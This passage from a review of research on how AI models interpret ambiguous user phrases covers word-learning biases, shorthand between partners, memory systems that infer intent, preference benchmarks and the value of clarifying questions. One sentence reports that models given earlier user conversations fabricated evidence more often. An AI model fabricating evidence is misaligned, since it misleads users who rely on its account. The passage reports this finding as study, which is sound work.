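The right-hand column uses much the same reasoning as SHRDLURN's pragmatic listener. In the first row, it raised accuracy from near chance to 80% without any change to the training. A developer could therefore add the assumption when a system interprets a phrase, even if the system hadn't learned it. With photographs, the same change raised accuracy only from 44% to 59%, compared with 45% for guessing. The networks also have to tell the objects apart, which is harder with photographs than with symbols.

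Competition may also explain the bias in small speech models that learn to match spoken words with pictures. Training makes words compete for each picture and pictures compete for each word. *The mutual exclusivity bias of bilingual visually grounded speech models* reports that models trained on one language matched a new word with the new picture 66% to 68% of the time, where chance is 50%. The bias seems to arise because training pushes familiar words and pictures into tight, widely separated clusters, and new words and new pictures both land in the space between them.

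### Tests of larger models

Thai, Stojanov and colleagues (2025), in *MEBench*, gave a similar test to vision-language models, which take both pictures and text. Each picture showed a furnished room with one or two familiar toys and one invented object, and the model had to answer a question such as "Where is the dax?" by marking a place in the picture. The scores count only cases where the model had recognised the familiar toys. Converted into percentages, they show how often a model that pointed at one of these objects chose the new one:

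| Model | One familiar toy | Two familiar toys |
|---|---|---|
| CogVLM | 74% | 53% |
| F-LMM | 63% | 36% |
| LISA | 51% | 29% |
| Sa2VA | 48% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 29% |
| OMG-LLaVA | 44% | 16% |
| Pointing at random | 50% | 33% |

The second toy sharply lowered performance, which Thai and colleagues stress, but random pointing would account for much of that drop. Only CogVLM was clearly better than chance in both settings. Gemini's figures are based on few answers, because it marked nothing in nearly 90% of cases. Every model did better when the question first listed the objects, as in "a dog, a cat, and a dax". That list makes it fairly plain that the dax is neither the dog nor the cat, so a model may be able to use the assumption when the question names the alternatives. All six models are now old, and newer ones may do much better.

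Models trained only on text may not assume mutual exclusivity at all. In *Repetition Without Exclusivity*, Cacioli (2026) trained 45 small language models on about four million words of speech to children, then gave them passages such as "There is a cup and a book. That is a cup. This is a" and measured which word they predicted next. Mutual exclusivity favours "book", but naming the cup made "cup" more likely than before in 85% to 100% of test items, depending on the model's size and length of training.

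This is a sensible thing to learn from parents, who often repeat themselves. In these recordings, the nine common nouns that Cacioli tested had on average about a 36% chance of coming up again within three sentences, and "ball" had about 42%. The effect was weaker in models that predicted the text better, but it never reversed. The largest model had 33.5 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than any current chatbot, and Cacioli doesn't rule out a change at much larger scales.

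Cacioli suggests that a model may need objects for its words to refer to. But Gandhi and Lake's networks had objects and still failed, so objects alone can't be enough. Competition between words fits both results better.

Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Would you still call this Dax?*, examined the assumption in the reverse case, where something that already has a name is given a new one. They showed five vision-language models a picture with an invented name, such as a chair called a "blomwich", and asked for the name of an altered version of it. All five used the invented name least for familiar objects and most for wholly new ones, with hybrids such as a boar crossed with a toaster in between. Tür and colleagues liken this to mutual exclusivity. The models could also simply be giving the answer they learned most strongly, since pictures of chairs are so often labelled "chair".

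Either way, the tendency would be awkward in an assistant, because users mostly invent phrases for things that already have plain names.

### Shorthand between partners

When two people keep referring to the same things, they usually settle on short names for them. For example, "the one that looks like an amber-orange colored dinosaur" becomes "the dinosaur". The short name works because both partners remember the long one. Psychologists study this with reference games, in which a speaker describes one item from a set, a listener tries to pick it out, and the same items come up repeatedly.

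Language models haven't tended to settle on short, consistent descriptions unprompted. In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) designed a text-only task in which the speaker had to describe each of four everyday items six times without naming it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and two smaller models didn't shorten their descriptions. They often made them longer and kept introducing new words for the same item.

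Hua and colleagues then trained the two smaller models on examples from television scripts in which a character refers to something again in fewer words. Over the six rounds, one model's descriptions shrank by 26%, from 42 characters to 31, and the other's by 14%. Human speakers' descriptions shrank to about 17 characters, but that figure excludes the 35.5% of people whose wording kept changing, some of whom had misunderstood the instructions.

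Models can also learn shorthand without human examples. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) had models play picture games with each other. The speaker produced four descriptions each turn, and training favoured the shortest one that the listener interpreted correctly. In later games with people, the trained model's messages became 41% shorter for photographs and 29% shorter for abstract shapes, while the listeners' accuracy rose. Rewarding success alone made messages 7% longer, and rewarding brevity alone brought a simulated listener's accuracy close to chance. A chatbot is therefore unlikely to develop shorthand if its training doesn't penalise length.

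*Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared 45 pairs of GPT-5 models with 42 pairs of people in a game with 20 abstract shapes. Late in the session, people used only about 30% as many content words per round as at the start, while the models still used about 90%. With their long descriptions, the models picked the right shape in 95% of rounds, but they made more mistakes in later rounds.

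To test whether partners influenced each other's wording, the researchers also built artificial pairs by combining rounds from two different games about the same shape. About one in five turns between real human partners contained wording that the pair shared, but hardly any did in the artificial pairs. For the models, the figure was about 98% in both real and artificial pairs, so they evidently had a common vocabulary before the games began.

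However, this measure could hardly have detected any further influence. The models' turns averaged about 59 tokens against seven for people, so nearly every turn was bound to share something, and a real partner could raise a score of 98% by almost nothing. The models also had less chance to develop shorthand, and nobody had asked them to be brief. Their games stopped if a speaker gave away the target's label, and each shape came up only 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 times for people.

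These studies mostly test whether a model produces shorthand, but an assistant asked to "clean this up" has to understand it. Models have done better at understanding. Hua and colleagues cite an earlier study in which models were nearly as good as people in the listener's role.

But a listener in these games has the whole exchange, including the long descriptions that came first. A user may begin with "correct the grammar but leave the length alone" and, after a few weeks, type only "clean this up". If the assistant has no memory of earlier conversations, it gets the short phrase without the long one that explained it. The instructions then become more ambiguous just as the user stops feeling the need to explain them.

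## Assistants that infer intent from a user's history

An assistant that keeps a record of earlier conversations can look up what the user meant by "clean this up" last time. Several research systems from 2025 and 2026 do this, but they store different information. What they store largely determines whether they can mistake a common meaning for the one the user intended.

### A library of past intents

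*IntPro* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language model that infers what a user wants and passes its conclusion to the model that does the task. It keeps a separate library for each user, where each entry contains a past situation, what the user meant, and a sentence explaining how the situation indicated that meaning. For example, an entry might record that the user sent a letter full of misplaced commas, said "clean this up" and wanted the grammar corrected.

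When a new request arrives, IntPro decides whether to consult the library at all. If it does, it follows four steps:

1. It writes one or more guesses at the intent, in the same form as the stored explanations.
2. For each guess, it finds the few stored explanations closest in meaning.
3. It ranks those records by how many of the guesses led to them, and then by how close the match was.
4. It reads the top two or four records alongside the new request and chooses an intent.

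Liu and colleagues tested this on three datasets, using the same trained model with three different policies. The figures are the share of intents the model got right.

| Dataset | Possible intents | Never consults the library | Always consults it | Decides each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages that readers highlighted | 12 | 48.7% | 45.4% | 51.5% |
| Lines spoken by scripted characters | 30 | 67.3% | 66.9% | 69.7% |
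| Social media posts | 7 | 75.5% | 77.2% | 79.6% |

Training includes a reward for deciding well when to consult the library. Without that reward, the model scored about three or four points lower on each dataset.

Always looking at the user's history made results worse on two of the three datasets. In one case, a character said "Just do nothing" as advice. The retrieved records were mostly denials, and they led the model to change its answer from the correct one to "oppose".

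IntPro counts how many guesses lead to the same record, then leaves the choice to a language model. It doesn't eliminate meanings or calculate their probabilities. A common intent has more entries, so it is more likely to fill the two or four places. If the right intent isn't among the guesses, the most useful records may never be retrieved.

However, every stored record in these tests already had a label giving the user's true intent. The system therefore doesn't link "Shorten it" to a meaning just because a draft was long, and it avoids the problem in the word-learning models, where a frequent meaning competes with the correct one. A real assistant would have to get those labels from somewhere other than its own guesses. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested unlabelled histories.

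The IntPro paper breaks down some results by how common the intent was, but for only four of the 30 intents in the dialogue data. On all four, the two rarest and the two most common, IntPro beat a version trained only to output labels. The largest gain was on a rare intent, "emphasize". Rare intents still seem to be harder, though. On the highlighted passages, IntPro was right 51% of the time, while its average F1 score was 33% when every intent counted equally. Competition from common intents could explain that gap, but so could a shortage of training examples.

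### Habits and one-off requests

*PersonalAlign* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses how often an intent recurs to decide how much a user can leave unsaid. The researchers started from about 20,000 records of what 91 people did on their Android phones over two months, and divided the intents into three kinds. A momentary intent rarely recurs, so the user has to spell it out. A preference recurs often enough for the user to omit the details. A routine recurs so regularly, at the same time or in the same setting, that an assistant could suggest it unprompted.

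To find candidate preferences and routines, the researchers compared each recent request with the ten most similar ones in that person's history and averaged the similarity scores, giving a little weight to time and setting. The distribution of scores had three overlapping peaks, which the researchers used to set rough boundaries. Annotators then checked the candidates and settled on 775 preferences and 215 routines.

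Lyu and colleagues found that leaving a user's preferred details out of the instructions hurt every agent they tested. Their score gives more weight to early steps, because an early mistake such as opening the wrong app spoils everything that follows. Qwen3-VL's score fell from 52.9 with full instructions to 26.6 with vague ones. Showing the model the most similar past records raised the score to 35.4, and their own memory system, HIM-Agent, raised it to 42.3.

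HIM-Agent works mainly by counting similar records. Each day it groups records that have similar instructions and actions, and keeps a typical example from each group. A large, consistent group can become a routine. With this memory, GPT-5.1 made a suggestion in 49% of the situations where the user needed no help, down from 62% when it saw only recent records.

Counting is safer here than in the word-learning models because HIM-Agent counts what the user actually did. If the user never shortens a draft, shortening gets no points, however plausible it was. If "clean this up" sometimes leads to corrected commas and sometimes to cuts, HIM-Agent can put the two in separate groups. It then has to choose between them, and if it always chose the larger group, it would get every exception wrong.

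Lyu and colleagues' test can't show how often that happens, because it never pairs a vague instruction with a rare intent. They wrote vague instructions only for intents that the user's history supported, and by their definition a momentary intent comes with a full instruction.

### Confidence instead of a single answer

*How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) reviews 198 papers on interactive AI systems published between 2016 and August 2026. It concludes that when a user's intent is uncertain, existing methods tend to settle on one interpretation and act on it, though it gives no percentage. It also reports that almost none of the systems distinguish a tentative wish from a firm intention.

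They give General User Models as an example of a more promising direction. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that stores plain statements about a person, each with a confidence rating from 1 to 10. A language model reads emails or screenshots, then writes and rates a statement such as "the user regularly corrects grammar before sending". It then retrieves related statements and revises them to reflect the new one. In one example, it combines two observations about ice cream recipes, each rated 6, into a general statement about the user's habits rated 10.

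Shaikh and colleagues built such models from the last 200 emails of each of 18 people, who then judged a sample of the statements. About 76% were accurate, including all of those with the highest confidence. The confidence ratings had a Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, of 0.17, where 0 is perfect. Without the retrieval step, the score was 0.36, which is worse than rating every statement at 50%. But rating every statement at 76% would have scored about 0.18, so the full system's ratings were only slightly more informative than its average accuracy.

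This approach weighs evidence by probability only loosely, because the language model is prompted for its confidence ratings and nothing makes the ratings of rival statements add up to 100%. For example, "wants the grammar fixed" and "wants shorter text" could both be rated 10. Frequent but irrelevant evidence can also lead to wrong inferences. Some participants' models focused too much on their finances or a recent purchase, and one treated a phishing email as a sign of the person's interests.

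The system has an advantage over strict elimination because it never deletes a statement. A statement whose confidence falls to zero stays on file, but searches leave it out by default.

### The benchmarks mostly leave out strong rivals

No published experiment appears to test how the number of examples an assistant needs changes with how often a user has each intent, or with how often a rival reading is plausible. The closest test compares ways of extracting a preference from a fixed history.

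Yang, Ki and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaTrail*, had AI agents browse real websites as 200 invented users. A typical request was to find a book in the genre the user usually enjoys. Yang and colleagues checked whether simple counting could recover the preference:

| Method | Correct, requests for one website | Correct, requests for several |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the most frequent interaction | 6.9% | 13.2% |
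| The same, given only the relevant sessions | 41.4% | 39.9% |
| The same, also told what type of preference to look for | 86.0% | 77.6% |
| Language model with the whole history and no such help | 61.9% | 67.0% |

Counting failed at first because the most frequent interactions were clicks on search buttons, menus and cookie banners. These clicks are common whatever the user wants, just as long drafts are common from a wordy user, so a method that doesn't account for base rates wrongly counts the clicks as preferences. The language model was much better at filtering them out.

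The agents that had to use these preferences on live websites succeeded less often as the number of past sessions grew. Most extra sessions are about something else and make the relevant ones harder to find, whereas in the basic word-learning models another use of a word can only help.

Yang and colleagues gave each user one stable preference of each kind and kept conflicting ones out of the history. For *iPrefBench*, Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had experts revise the data whenever the evidence for a preference was weak or mixed. Both choices make the right answer clear enough to score. They also remove the nearly constant rival that causes the delay in the models, so good results on these benchmarks wouldn't show that an assistant could cope with one. Yang and colleagues say their method could also generate users with several coexisting preferences, which would be a good start toward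 testing this.

*PairPref* (2026) comes closer to the case where a phrase's meaning changes. It pairs situations that have the same stored preference and the same request, but the assistant should use the preference in one and set it aside in the other. The pairs vary whether the preference applies, but not how common it is.

### How well current agents infer and ask

Ning and colleagues published iPrefBench in October 2026. It has 130 vague tasks across 26 simulated phone apps. The agent receives a history of 3,051 events in the life of one invented user and can ask a simulated version of that user questions. If the user asks it to book "my usual restaurant" for tomorrow, the agent can find the restaurant in the history but has to ask the user for the time and the number of people.

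The best of seven models, Claude Opus 5, met 91.6% of the criteria for carrying out the requested operations, but got everything right in only 47.7% of tasks. It handled 76.3% of the details it could infer from the user's history and 51.3% of those it had to ask about. It fell short mainly because it asked for only 44% of the details that the history couldn't supply. No other model asked for more than 26%. Stronger models have come out since, so these figures probably understate what is now possible.

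The benchmark includes 11 tasks in which the request contradicts the user's habit, and 10 in which recent behaviour departs from the long-run pattern. An agent that chose the most frequent past option would fail the second kind. These tasks are useful tests of whether an assistant lets common intents override rarer ones, but there are too few to reveal small differences.

*ProcessPrefBench* (2026) uses three months of real dialogue from two people to test whether a model applies a user's way of working to a new task weeks later. Giving three models the relevant earlier conversation helped them follow the user's standards, but it also made them fabricate evidence more often. The models didn't have to find that conversation themselves.

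### Showing several interpretations at once

An assistant can reply to an ambiguous request without choosing one reading. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a model to list the plausible interpretations of a request and answer each one. In one of their examples, a request for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the model writes one database query that applies the budget to both genres and another that applies it only to the thrillers.

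The IntentRL method rewards the model for covering as many of the known valid answers as possible when a request is ambiguous, and for not adding unnecessary answers when it is clear. The training data must include several valid answers to each ambiguous request, but it doesn't need written interpretations.

On ambiguous questions about short passages, the trained model found every valid answer 61% of the time. A model almost sixty times as large did so 50% of the time when it was only told to consider different interpretations. On ambiguous database requests, the trained model found every answer 74% of the time, while the best of the larger models did so 18% of the time. But when a question about a passage had only one meaning, only 41% of the answers the trained model offered were right.

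For "clean this up", the assistant could return a corrected draft and a shortened one, each labelled. This method doesn't use the user's history, so the assistant can't favour a wrong meaning just because that meaning was also plausible in the last hundred drafts. But the assistant also learns nothing about the user unless it saves the user's choice. Saving it would add a correctly labelled record, which is what IntPro's library needs.

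The user's choice is only useful if the list contains what they want. If they wanted a better layout, picking the corrected draft would mislead the assistant. Ram and colleagues also point out that some users haven't decided what they want, and form a preference by reacting to the options. Their choice then depends partly on what the assistant offered, and may be poor evidence of what they meant when they used the phrase earlier.

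### One question in place of a hundred drafts

Suppose "clean this up" is equally likely to mean "fix the grammar" or "shorten this". Whichever the user means, the other meaning is also plausible for 99 drafts in 100, so a\* is 0.99. The assistant therefore has a 1% chance of learning which one the user means from a single draft. Otherwise, the odds stay even.

In information theory, the uncertainty between two equally likely readings is one bit. The next draft removes 0.01 bits on average, while a clear answer to "Should I fix the grammar or shorten it?" removes the whole bit. By this measure, the answer is as useful as 100 drafts. This understates its value, because the assistant would need 459 drafts to be 99% sure of separating the two readings.

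The user's answer is useful even if it is sometimes wrong. If the user misreads the question one time in 20, the answer still turns even odds into odds of 19 to 1.

The best yes-or-no question splits the probability as evenly as possible. Suppose the user means grammar or length with a probability of 45% each, and politeness or layout with 5% each. Asking "Should I shorten it?" removes about 0.99 bits of uncertainty on average, while asking "Should I make it more polite?" removes only 0.29. Similarly, an agent that can choose its own tasks finds a person's reward by repeatedly halving the range. The assistant should also accept "neither" as an answer, in case it has overlooked the intended meaning.

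Whether an assistant should ask what a phrase means depends on how long the answer will stay true. Suppose a wrong draft causes ten times as much trouble as a question, and the assistant is 95% sure of its reading. For one draft, guessing causes half as much trouble as asking, on average, so asking isn't worthwhile. But if the phrase has a fixed meaning and the user will send 100 such drafts without complaining, guessing causes 50 times as much expected trouble as asking once. If the meaning changes from one occasion to the next, the answer helps only with the current request.

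### What questions gain and cost

*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models often fail to ask for clarification even when they can tell that a request is ambiguous. Its test included 575 ambiguous questions with about 4.3 interpretations each. In *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), the best model asked the right question 30% of the time when a programming request needed only one, and success dropped sharply when a request needed more. The models in that second test included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now old.

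Asking users more questions doesn't reliably improve results. When Ning and colleagues added a separate clarification phase to iPrefBench, agents completed more tasks but also asked more needless questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to ask for details that would affect a software task and that users could plausibly provide. The model solved 36.8% of tasks, about the same as GPT-5, but asked an average of 3.0 questions compared with GPT-5's 5.1. Additional questions often left the results unchanged or made them worse.

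*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) supports choosing questions by how much uncertainty they remove. A model trained this way needed 1.3 rounds of clarification per task, compared with 3.9 to 5.1 for general-purpose models. It completed 17.8% of tasks, against 18.1% for the best large model. Most tasks still failed, so ambiguity can't have been the only obstacle.

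Clarifying questions also change how people treat the result. *Is That Clear?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who were asked such questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the answer and were more willing to use it unchanged. They were more likely to leave an error uncorrected if it was on a point the assistant had asked about.

A user who has just answered "grammar, please" may therefore be less likely to notice that the assistant missed half the mistakes. That makes the user's corrections less reliable as evidence, which the assistant may need later. For example, the limit on mistakes in repeated inverse reinforcement learning holds only if the user notices and corrects every serious error.
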